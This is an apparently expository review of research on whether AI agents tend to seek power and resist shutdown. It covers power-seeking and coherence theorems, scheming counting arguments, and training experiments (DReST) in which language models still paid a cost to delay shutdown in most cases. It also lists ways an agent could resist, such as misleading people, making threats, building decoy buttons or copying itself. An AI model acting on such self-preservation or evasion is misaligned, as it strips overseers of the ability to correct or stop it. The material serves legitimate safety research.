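Step 4 also needs a premise missing from the list, that changing rewards in the new states does not affect what was optimal in training. This can fail if the agent could have reached the new states during training but never did. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 received a reward of 1 per step by staying in its warehouse, though it could have left for a yard with no way back. From the yard it can shut down, for a single reward of 8, or go to a shed and stay there. The yard and the shed give no reward. The total discounted reward is 10 for staying in the warehouse and about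 7.5 for leaving to shut down, so the robot's behaviour in training was optimal. After the swap, the shed gives 8 per step, and the total for leaving rises to about 66. A robot with that goal would have left the warehouse, so the new reward function is not compatible with training.

There are twelve ways to distribute these four rewards (1, 8, 0 and 0) among the warehouse, the yard, shutdown and the shed, and five of them are compatible with training. The theorem predicts that, in the yard, at least as many of the five favour the shed as favour shutdown, but two favour shutdown, one favours the shed and two favour neither. This counterexample satisfies the conditions the paper lists. However, the proof works if the agent could not reach the new states during training, just as the CoinRun agent could not reach a level with the coin in a new place.

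Krakovna and Kramar concluded that, under their simplifying assumptions, incentives to seek power can be "probable" (likely to arise in trained agents) and "predictive" (useful for anticipating bad behaviour in new situations).

### The case for taking the theorems seriously

Critics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker had suggested that people worry about power-seeking AI because they imagine machines with human instincts. Turner and colleagues' agents avoid shutdown without any instinct to survive or dislike of being shut down, because their environment lets them bring about more outcomes while running than after being switched off. Real environments offer far more outcomes than a hall with three rooms, so Turner and colleagues expected the tendency to be stronger there.

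Turner and Tadepalli argue that the tendency to seek power may be hard to remove without making AI less useful. Developers want training methods flexible enough that changing the reward function produces an agent that does a different task well. But a method that flexible could also be redirected from outcomes that need little power to outcomes that need a lot. In their view, the agents of 2022 posed no danger because they could not learn such complicated behaviour, and this protection would disappear as training improved.

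Good behaviour in training would not show that an agent will accept shutdown, because many different goals can produce that behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar's result gives a reason to expect that most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown in sufficiently unfamiliar situations. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from counting permutations about what any particular agent will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the convergence claim but argues that it may be of limited use in predicting how future AI will behave.

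## 2024 to 2026: what the power-seeking theorems do and do not show

Alexander Turner, who led the work on two of the main papers, is one of the harshest critics of the power-seeking theorems. In an early online discussion, another researcher told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The researcher argued that the optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with vast knowledge, which doesn't help us predict what people do. Turner replied that optimal agents were a simpler case to start from. Turner later added a note to the discussion, conceding that the critic had been right and that not listening had been "a serious error". In the same note, Turner still defended a narrower use of the theorems, for agents that plan with their own utility function.

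Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), calling the two papers "irrelevant counting arguments" in a footnote and regretting the thousands of hours spent proving such theorems. Turner blamed the common belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. In the algorithms that developers use, the reward roughly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. A network trained this way can behave well without having reward as its goal. The 2021 theorems describe the best behaviour for a given reward function, so they apply to a trained agent only if the agent pursues that function.

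Turner had not found a mistake in the proofs. The essay argued only against the fear that models trained on text and then lightly tuned with human feedback would turn against people unprompted. In a comment below it, Turner agreed that training an AI for a very long time to pursue outcomes in many different situations could be a very bad idea.

### Counting functions and counting programs

Turner's essay grew out of a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had described a counting argument for expecting scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, but a model that behaves well for the intended reasons needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one unless something favours the alternative.

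Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. A function that fits all the examples can give any of the 19,999 possible sums for each of the other pairs, so a typical one gets only about one in 20,000 of the unseen problems right. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would have memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition. In fact, it could solve problems it had not seen.

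Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has also argued that scheming is likely, agreed that counting functions is a mistake. According to Turner's essay, Hubinger said that we should instead count a network's parameter settings, or programs, which can give a very different answer. Suppose a program is a string of 10 bits. If a simple rule needs only the first 3 bits, the other 7 can be anything, so 2⁷ = 128 programs implement it. Only one program implements a rule that needs all 10 bits, so a random program is 128 times as likely to follow the simple rule. Because this way of counting favours simple rules, it can predict that a network will learn to add, and the parallel with memorising no longer refutes it.

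The dispute is then about which goals have the most parameter settings. Defenders of the counting argument think that unwanted goals far outweigh the intended one by any reasonable measure. But nobody has worked out such a measure for real networks, and Turner reports that Hubinger accepts this. Turner also thinks programs in general are a poor guide to neural networks.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post asked what counting possibilities adds once some have more weight than others. The number of wrong answers doesn't matter if we have a good way of finding the right one. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong.

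Belrose and Pope's example is decisive against counting functions, but it is much weaker evidence that AI systems will not scheme, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Turner makes the same point. Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because they think scheming would be hard for networks to learn. They only sketched their reasons for this, and such a low figure needs more support. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, still applies the argument to the chance that a superintelligent AI would want to kill people.

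### How many states count as being off?

Counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope point out that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so the chance is 1/4 if every area is equally likely and 1/8 if every volume is.

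Turner and colleagues' count has the same weakness. When the robot can shut down or stay forever in one of three rooms, shutdown is best in a quarter of the ways to assign four different rewards. If the robot can shut down with its arm raised, lowered or folded, and we count these as three states, then three of the six final states are forms of shutdown, so shutdown is best in half of the assignments. If we distinguish 97 arm positions, shutdown is best in 97% of the assignments, although the robot and the rooms are the same. Krakovna and Kramar's bound also depends on how we describe the states. With ten states to which the agent can keep returning, at least 91% of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Splitting each of these states into ten raises the bound to 99%.

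Thorstad built an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room contains several states, and shutdown is a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that, for most distributions of reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

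Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two replies, both of which create problems for them. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by giving every AI a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this more plausible, but it means the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

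A defender might say that goals are usually about the outside world, which a running robot can affect far more than one that is off. That seems reasonable, but it is an additional premise about which differences an AI's goals are sensitive to, since the theorem takes the list of states as given.

### From avoiding shutdown to harming people

Thorstad's other objections concern what follows if the count is right. People cite the theorems to support the claim that AI systems may permanently take power away from humanity. Turner and colleagues' result is about avoiding shutdown. It helps answer the argument that we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try.

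Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, but their theorems do not by themselves establish this. Taking everything it can is not necessarily how an agent keeps its options open, because it could lose options by removing people it might have interacted with. The result that agents tend to move to states with more power does not close the gap either. In the paper's sense, having power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent can seek that in order to save whales or help humanity. These objections apply mainly to people who cite the paper as proof of the conjecture.

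Thorstad also questions what we can learn by permuting an agent's values. Suppose a man who meets an old lady at a crossing values helping her across at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rob her, but that doesn't show that he could easily have been that person. If he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, at −500, helping is the best option in only a quarter of the permutations. Nobody would conclude that having more crimes available makes him more dangerous.

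Thorstad argues that this is because the man learned his values, and that an AI trained in reasonably well-chosen environments will learn its values too. An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), made the point in terms of the system's designers. The theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may well be hard, but that needs a separate argument.

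The example of the old lady works because we already know that most people learn not to rob her. The dispute is about whether training gives an AI similarly decent values, and Thorstad's optimism about that is also a premise. The objection does show that we cannot settle the dispute by counting permutations.

Krakovna and Kramar came closer to doing so, because they counted only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects their assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Suppose you find someone's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never been in this situation, but you are not equally likely to do each of these, because you know about theft and snakes. If all the goals were equally likely, an AI that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would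 have learned nothing about whether to steal albino snakes.

This is a strong objection to the numbers, and it also undermines a step in the proof. Krakovna and Kramar swap the rewards of two unfamiliar states and rely on the rewards of familiar states staying the same. If an agent instead values general features of a situation, such as whether someone has asked it to stop, changing the rewards of unfamiliar states also changes those of familiar ones. The new reward function may then no longer fit the agent's behaviour in training.

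Their broader concern still holds, because an agent can learn the wrong feature. The CoinRun agent applied what it had learned to new levels, but it had learned to run to the end. In that case, according to another comment on Belrose and Pope's post, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek the coin.

### What random desires make likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to re-examine instrumental convergence. He granted the premise that critics dispute most, that an AI's desires are like a random draw from all possible desires, and asked whether a perfectly rational agent with such desires would favour some acts over others.

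Gallow's model gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much the agent would like it. We don't know these numbers in advance. Gallow assumes that they all have the same expected value, that each is equally likely to fall above or below that value by any given amount, and that learning one tells us nothing about the others. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

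If there are only two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever their consequences. With three or more, some acts can be likelier choices than others, and Gallow found three such tendencies. But with n acts, each still has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose that one act leads to a single known outcome, while two others could each lead to any of a thousand equally likely outcomes. The expected utility of each uncertain act is an average of a thousand random numbers, so it will be close to the mean of the distribution those numbers come from. The certain act's utility is above that mean about half the time, which usually makes it the best of the three. Otherwise it is usually the worst. The agent therefore picks the certain act about 50% of the time and each of the others about 25%. Gallow's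 general proof assumes that the desires follow a bell curve.

**Keeping its desires.** Suppose the agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets it pick the better of two. If its values for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

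An agent sees a new prize each day and must take it or wait, and the game ends once it takes one. With ten prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so on the first day the agent usually waits to keep the other nine available.

The last of these supports Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open. But Gallow found no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology, greater intelligence or power. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may even be leaving more to chance, because it doesn't know what it will choose afterwards. Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it lives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

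Even the tendencies Gallow found only make some acts more likely than others. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but still an unlikely one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also challenge the second tendency, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

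Gallow's results depend on how he describes outcomes. In his main cases, an outcome includes the act that led to it, so two different acts never lead to the same outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may dislike interrupting its work to gather resources, and Gallow thinks we shouldn't rule this out in advance. Turner and colleagues attach rewards only to states, so an agent in their model cannot dislike an act for its own sake. If an agent can, every act has some chance of being its favourite, and any general tendency is harder to find.

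### Power as a range of possible results

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) tries to rescue what is right in the convergence claim. The model is a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, until the agent reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility over those outcomes. Its utility function is random, and Tarsney assumes only three things about how it is drawn:

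- Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely a function is.
- No range of utility functions is ruled out.
- The agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

Unlike Turner and colleagues, Tarsney does not assume that the agent adds up rewards over time or moves among a fixed set of states.

A plan for getting through the tree gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery, and measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries available to it. There are several ways to say that position A has a wider range than position B, and they lead to different predictions about an agent that has to choose between them:

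| How A compares with B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers more than B after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction after we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose A, but not certain |

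The first comparison covers survival, with some idealisation. An agent that no longer exists does nothing, and an agent that survives can also do nothing, so survival offers at least the same lottery and usually others too. This doesn't contradict Gallow's roulette example, because an agent can prefer being alive to being dead and still risk its life for what it might gain. Tarsney gives a similar argument for acquiring free information and a more tentative one for resources such as money, which may help with almost any goal.

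Gallow had warned that if we define power as an ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks, it is trivially useful and nothing interesting follows. Tarsney answers that agents will also take risks for power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 where it is and 0.9 in a more powerful position, but trying to get there may lead to an outcome worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 44%.

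The larger problem is that real choices rarely fit the table. Most involve trade-offs, in which each position offers something that the other lacks. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all positions by power can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses a pair of positions like these, shown here with four possible outcomes:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
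- In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets 1 in the first position, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. We therefore cannot say which position a random agent will probably choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

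This is a small no-go theorem that assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals beyond the three conditions. Someone who knew what kinds of goals training tends to produce could make predictions that the theorem otherwise rules out.

The ranking problem matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's utility function, no position is better than this. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive, so most agents with a good chance of gaining it would want it unless seeking it required large sacrifices or they already expected to do very well. If AI systems instead face many competitors, and pursuing power is risky and closes off other options, the theorems predict much less.

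Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, so they cannot dislike particular acts, as Gallow allows. Tarsney suggests that this omission may not matter much if we don't know an agent's goals, because the agent is as likely to be drawn to seeking power as to be averse to it. Such preferences would make the agent harder to predict, but they need not cancel the overall tendency to seek power. Tarsney leaves a full analysis to later work.

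Even an agent that seeks power may not take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. In the sense used here, each has absolute power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and will not defer. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, but thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

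### The argument without the theorems

Some researchers think the case for expecting AI systems to seek power never depended on these theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the danger, bases his argument on which plans would work in the world, not on how many goals favor seeking power. He argues that if a plan that disempowers people would produce more paperclips, a strong enough search for ways to make paperclips will find it, however the search works. Others point to economics, biology and computer security, where competitors often gain by accumulating resources, whatever they ultimately want.

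Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has objected that this reasoning treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. He thinks one of its hidden assumptions is that an AI consistently pursues a single narrow goal. A programming assistant might understand that controlling more computers would help it finish its task and still just write the code, because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that such arguments need an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal.

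Defenders reply that a system without any such drive would be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, and that someone else could build a more powerful system that had it. This is a claim about what future tasks will require and what developers will build. It does not depend on goals being random, but it still assumes that the most capable systems will choose actions by searching for whatever best achieves a goal.

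## 2023 to 2026: shutdown theorems and the axiom of complete preferences

Many people in AI safety have believed that a capable AI system must maximise expected utility, because otherwise it could be exploited. They often described this claim as a theorem. The claim depends on an axiom called completeness, which also matters for proofs that useful AI agents will interfere with their own shutdown.

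### The argument from exploitation

Suppose someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose, and San Jose to Berkeley. If a taxi ride costs $20, they can take three rides, each to a city they prefer, and end up where they started with $60 less. A series of trades that exploits someone's preferences in this way is called a money pump. Yudkowsky discusses a similar example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and calls it one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems".

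The argument built on these theorems has three steps:

1. Unless an agent acts as an expected utility maximiser, it is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. They will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.

People who use this argument often add that such systems would acquire resources and resist shutdown. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version, in which the need to avoid such losses only pushes AI systems towards pursuing goals.

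In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems that people cited for the first step and put the conclusion in the title of an online post, *There are no coherence theorems*. The best known of these theorems is by the economist Oskar Morgenstern and John von Neumann, whose proof about hidden variables came up earlier.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
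| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | Any link to exploitation |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent can be led into bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | A reason for completeness, which it assumes |

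The four axioms in the first row are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Money pumps could still support the claim if they could exploit every agent that violates any of these axioms. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. All four arguments therefore depend on whether money pumps can exploit every agent with incomplete preferences.

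### A money pump for completeness

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, even if it will choose something when it has to. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot makes them prefer it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

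Suppose an agent with this gap owns the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent accepts, since it does not prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept. If it does, it has the egg back but has lost the dollar. This can happen even if the agent knew about both offers from the beginning.

The agent did not have to accept the second trade. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. This agent has turned down the egg with a dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album.

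The same rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. Thornley also proved that following it never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would force it to act against its preferences only if B were worse than A, leaving C as the only permitted choice, and C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A and would have taken A in the first place.

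The rule does affect behaviour. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it always refuses the egg alone, just as it would if it preferred the album. An agent that remembers many rejected options may therefore come to act as if more of its preferences were complete.

### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on Thornley's post called its title "straightforwardly wrong" and thought critics needed a stronger case against completeness and against other arguments from exploitation. Other readers use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some respect to avoid some self-defeating behaviour. The Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem fit that description.

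Who has to defend completeness matters more than the dispute over the name. People who predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility assume completeness, so they need a reason to expect it, and none of the cited theorems provides one. The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), that the argument from exploitation fails. But Thornley showed only that an agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences, so training might still produce them for some other reason.

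The history resembles that of von Neumann's additivity premise. Completeness was the first axiom on the list, but Thornley thinks the error began with a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked it, and went uncorrected for more than a decade.

### Six conditions and a button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) then addressed the problem, posed by Soares and colleagues, of designing a useful agent that obeys its shutdown button without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues had studied expected utility maximisers, but Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents.

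The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else about what follows. The first theorem assumes six conditions:

- **Option set independence:** the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward induction:** it predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to judge its present actions.
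- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** it does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to influence the button.
- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:** moving probability between things it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better chances:** it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

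Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause it if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button.

Suppose the delivery robot's button has a 30% chance of being pressed if the robot leaves it alone, 5% if the robot interferes with it and 90% if the robot provokes someone. The third and fourth conditions ensure that carrying on is equally attractive to the robot whichever action it took, and the same is true of being shut down. The three actions therefore differ only in their chances of carrying on, which are 70%, 95% and 10%. If the robot prefers carrying on to being shut down, "better chances" implies that it prefers 95% to 70%, so it interferes. The proof does not need a utility function, and completeness is not among its conditions.

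### Where completeness enters

Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents would usually care whether someone pressed the button. If they rarely cared, the first theorem would not matter much. The second theorem assumes option set independence, transitivity and completeness. If an agent that satisfies these conditions has no preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them, so anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y.

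Thornley's example is an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts before an early or a late shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least when the time of shutdown is the same. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. Because the agent ranks the late outcomes strictly, it can be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome. It therefore lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs, and in each of the other 30 or more it would have a reason to influence the button.

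A third theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to do so. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first, and does not care whether it gets an extra step before shutdown if it would find nothing in that step. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and then being shut down, so it would give up those 50 facts to delay its shutdown by one step. More patient agents would give up more, but agents without patience are not very useful.

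Indifference does not solve this problem, because an agent that is exactly indifferent between carrying on and shutting down will prefer carrying on as soon as that option becomes slightly better. An agent with a preferential gap between the two may still have no preference after a small improvement.

Thornley treated the theorems much as Dardashti recommends. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, so Thornley examined them one by one. For example, an agent that did not think even one step ahead would be useless, and giving up transitivity would not obviously help. In the 2024 paper, Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train an agent to violate while keeping it both useful and safe, and mentioned completeness only as work in progress.

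Benavoli and colleagues start from a similar result but drop a different premise, the Archimedean property. This property implies that no value is infinitely larger than another, so enough delivered parcels would outweigh one ignored shutdown order. In their design, obeying a shutdown order takes priority over any amount of task performance. Like Thornley, they keep the goal but change how preferences are modelled mathematically.

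### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

When shutdown comes at the same time, whether early or late, the fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four. But it would have no preference between any early outcome and any late one, even between no facts and five, so all 36 of these pairs are gaps. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, and the second theorem does not apply.

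Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. This definition lets researchers train for POST and measure it, but it also raises the worry that an agent that picks its shutdown time at random in training might resist shutdown at random in real use.

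Their answer is that an agent in the real world can rarely choose a definite length. Its actions only change the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley has proved that POST, together with some further conditions, makes an agent "neutral", meaning that it never accepts a worse result for a given length in order to shift probability from one length to another.

Suppose an AI assistant is writing a summary of a legal case. It can leave its shutdown time alone or spend some of its effort on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely:

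| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises the expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent doesn't change its shutdown time, because the script lowers the score by 2 points no matter when shutdown comes.

### Training in gridworlds

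To train agents this way, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). An agent plays the same game many times in a row, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for the short length and about 1.11 for the long one.

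The agent cannot tell the rounds apart, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one round has both properties. Dividing by m stops the agent from earning more just because a longer game has more coins.

Thornley and colleagues first tested the method on simple agents in nine small grids. In one grid, the game lasts four steps unless the agent enters a square that extends it to eight. They scored each agent on two scales. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time. The agents learned to do well on both, and they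 did not take much longer to learn to collect coins than agents with an ordinary reward.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks and tested them in grids that were not used in training. With PPO, a common training algorithm, DReST agents scored 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness, while ordinary agents scored 0 and 0.67. A second algorithm gave similar results. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids.

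### Training language models

They also trained four language models on 2,048 prompts. In one prompt, the model has to analyse a dataset. It can shut down after 50,000 time steps and deliver work scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or shut down after 100,000 steps and deliver work scoring 9 or 7. The training rewards it for choosing randomly between the 5 and the 9 and avoiding the other two options.

On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. Cullen and colleagues estimated each score from eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly random chooser would average only about 0.90. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

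The harder test used choices like the legal summary, which had not appeared in training. This table gives the percentage of answers in which the model gave something up to make a later shutdown more likely. In the "small gain" test, doing so raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
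| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST reduced the percentage in every model, but on the main test these models still paid in at least about two thirds of cases. A neutral agent would score 0. The models also paid less often when there was less to gain, whereas a neutral agent would ignore the gain. They had learned to choose fairly randomly between definite lengths without becoming neutral about probabilities. Either they satisfy POST too loosely for Thornley's proof to apply, or they violate one of the proof's other conditions.

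If training had made the models more random in general, every percentage would have moved towards 50, so randomness cannot explain why Qwen fell to 44.6% on the small-gain test. The DReST models also still influenced shutdown at least 94% of the time in control questions where doing so improved the score and had no downside.

These results replace more impressive ones from April 2026, when Cullen and colleagues reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model. By October they had found that the order of the options explained part of the earlier results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and randomised the order.

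Cullen and colleagues want POST to work as a failsafe. Even if an agent learned bad goals, it would not resist shutdown as long as it remained neutral. This failsafe is only useful if POST is easier to instil reliably than good goals. Thornley expects that it is, because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe when a trajectory ends, but nobody has tested this. POST also does not stop an agent from creating other agents if doing so seems worthwhile regardless of when the agent itself is shut down.

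### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticises both the first theorem and POST. The theorem describes an agent that decides what to do about a button before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to.

A request can change what an agent believes. Suppose the delivery robot values carrying on at 10 if all goes well, carrying on at −100 if it causes an accident, and shutdown at 0. If it puts the probability of an accident at 1%, carrying on is worth 8.9. A request to stop might raise that probability to 20%, and carrying on would then be worth −12. All six conditions can still hold, but the robot now prefers to be shut down. For this to happen, it has to treat the request as good evidence and care about the harm, like the robot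 in the off-switch game.

An agent may also care about honouring requests. It would then not be indifferent between obeying an order and ignoring it, even if everything else were the same, which violates the condition of indifference to attempted button manipulation. Thorstad thinks agents that care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to satisfy this condition once someone has asked them to shut down.

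In the 2024 paper, Thornley had considered giving agents such an aversion. Developers could penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they had penalised. It could still mislead people about its behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or copy itself. The aversion might also be too weak to stop patient agents, if they will sometimes sacrifice a lot to influence the button.

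Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an AI that always does what we want, but an AI can fall short of that without being so indifferent to people. Thorstad compares such an AI to his dog, which does not always obey him but will not eat him.

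Thorstad and Thornley partly answer different questions. Thorstad asks whether the theorem shows that catastrophic resistance is likely. It does not, because it assumes nothing about what the agent believes after a request or whether the agent respects people. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will not resist, and the possibility that it has learned to respect requests does not provide that. Evidence about how AI systems respond to requests would help with both questions. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that most of the tested models disobeyed shutdown requests more often when they could not check who had sent them.

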